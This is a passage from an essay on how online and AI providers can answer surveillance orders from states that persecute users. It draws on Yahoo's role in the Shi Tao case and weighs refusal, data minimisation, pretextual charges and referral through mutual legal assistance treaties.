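Disclosing only what an order requires works well in a murder inquiry, because it keeps the police out of the parts of a suspect's life that don't concern the case. But it doesn't protect a man charged with sodomy, because the relevant information is what will convict him. Yahoo's lawyers checked their disclosure against the order, and Shi was still not protected.

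If the provider refuses all three orders, it protects the first two men but may let a murderer go free. It also needs to think about its staff before an order arrives. Yahoo's systems blocked employees in Hong Kong from accessing Yahoo China accounts, but staff in Beijing, whom the security service could reach, had access. A provider could instead lock out its staff in the hostile state. The police might still arrest a salesperson out of frustration, but she couldn't give them the chats.

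Withdrawing removes the people and property that the state could threaten, but the state may still send the same order by email. Old records can also remain at risk. In October 2005 Yahoo handed its Chinese business, including the records about Shi's case, to Alibaba, a Chinese company in which it took a stake of about 40 percent. This put its former users' data even further from American control. Before leaving, a provider should give local users time to save what they need, then delete their data or move it abroad.

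MacKinnon reports that critics proposed three remedies to Yahoo, including keeping its email servers out of China and telling users clearly where it stored their data. Google and Microsoft had avoided much of the problem by not hosting email in China. Yahoo's Chinese terms of service did mention disclosure to the authorities, but Shi may still have believed that a foreign brand was safer.

A provider that has no chats it can read, because it deletes them quickly or uses systems it can't read, never has to choose between protecting its users and protecting its staff. But it must decide on this before an order arrives, because deleting Salma's chats afterward would be destroying evidence, and a local employee could go to prison for it. The provider also couldn't give the police the murder suspect's chats, just as it couldn't give them the other two men's. And the police may not believe the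 provider. In the Brazilian case, WhatsApp said that it could not provide information it didn't have, and the police arrested the executive anyway.

A provider could refuse the first two orders and comply narrowly with the third, roughly as critics first proposed to Yahoo, but this compromise fails if the provider looks only at the name of the crime. Many colonial-era sodomy laws also cover rape, so an order under one of them could concern a man who raped a boy. A blasphemy charge could involve someone who urged a mob to burn down a minority's place of worship. A murder inquiry can also expose innocent people. If somebody kills a gay man, the police may demand the chats of every man who mentioned him, and then arrest the witnesses.

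The provider therefore has to ask what the suspect allegedly did. If the Covenant protects the alleged act, as it does consensual sex between adults or giving up a religion, the provider should refuse to disclose anything, including a name. If the suspect allegedly hurt someone, the provider can help, while leaving out data that would expose other people. If a murder suspect could face torture or execution, the provider should preferably tell the police to request the data through a mutual legal assistance treaty. The governments involved can then demand assurances about his treatment, which a company has little power to enforce.

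MacKinnon raises two objections to deciding which demands to refuse based on the alleged offense. The first is that employees with little training in law or human rights would have to decide what counts as a real crime. This has some force, although an employee who complies automatically is also deciding what happens to someone. Publishing a list of protected acts would leave less to individual judgment. The second objection is that in China this policy would effectively mean closing the business. That is probably right, but a provider with no staff or servers there has less to lose.

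### When the charge is a pretext

If a provider uses a list of protected acts to decide which demands to refuse, the state has an incentive to bring a different charge. Police who know that the provider refuses blasphemy cases can accuse a student of terrorism instead. They may not need to lie, because some states, including Russia and China, define terrorism or extremism broadly enough to cover peaceful dissent.

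Shi's case shows that a charge can reveal little about the alleged conduct. Leaking state secrets is a crime in most democracies, so the order could have concerned a spy selling missile designs. But there were some clues. The email address contained the number 1989, the year of the Tiananmen crackdown. The order also covered emails from February 22 onward, although Shi sent his notes on April 20. If Yahoo's lawyers had asked what the secrets were about and when they were leaked, they might have received no answer, or a threat, but they might also have learned enough to object or at least to narrow the order to one evening's emails.

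An AI provider can ask the same questions, and refuse if the police won't describe the alleged act. It can check whether the requested data fits the charge, since an investigation into a bomb plot shouldn't need a list of everyone who asked about leaving Islam. It can also keep track of how an agency has used earlier disclosures and consult human rights groups that know the country. Reading the student's chats to see whether he is a terrorist is more troubling, because another person would then know his secret.

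Even a careful provider will comply with some pretextual orders and refuse some genuine ones. Suppose a state sends 100 terrorism orders a year, and 30 of them are really aimed at dissenters. The provider's lawyers recognize 80 percent of the pretexts and wrongly reject 10 percent of the genuine orders. They would refuse 24 of the 30 pretexts, but the police would still get the chats of six dissenters. They would also refuse seven genuine orders, any of which might concern an attack that the police could have prevented.

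The provider could redirect doubtful orders to its own government instead of rejecting them. An American judge would then have to find probable cause, which is harder to fake than a charge. This could delay the seven genuine investigations by months unless the police could show that an attack was imminent.
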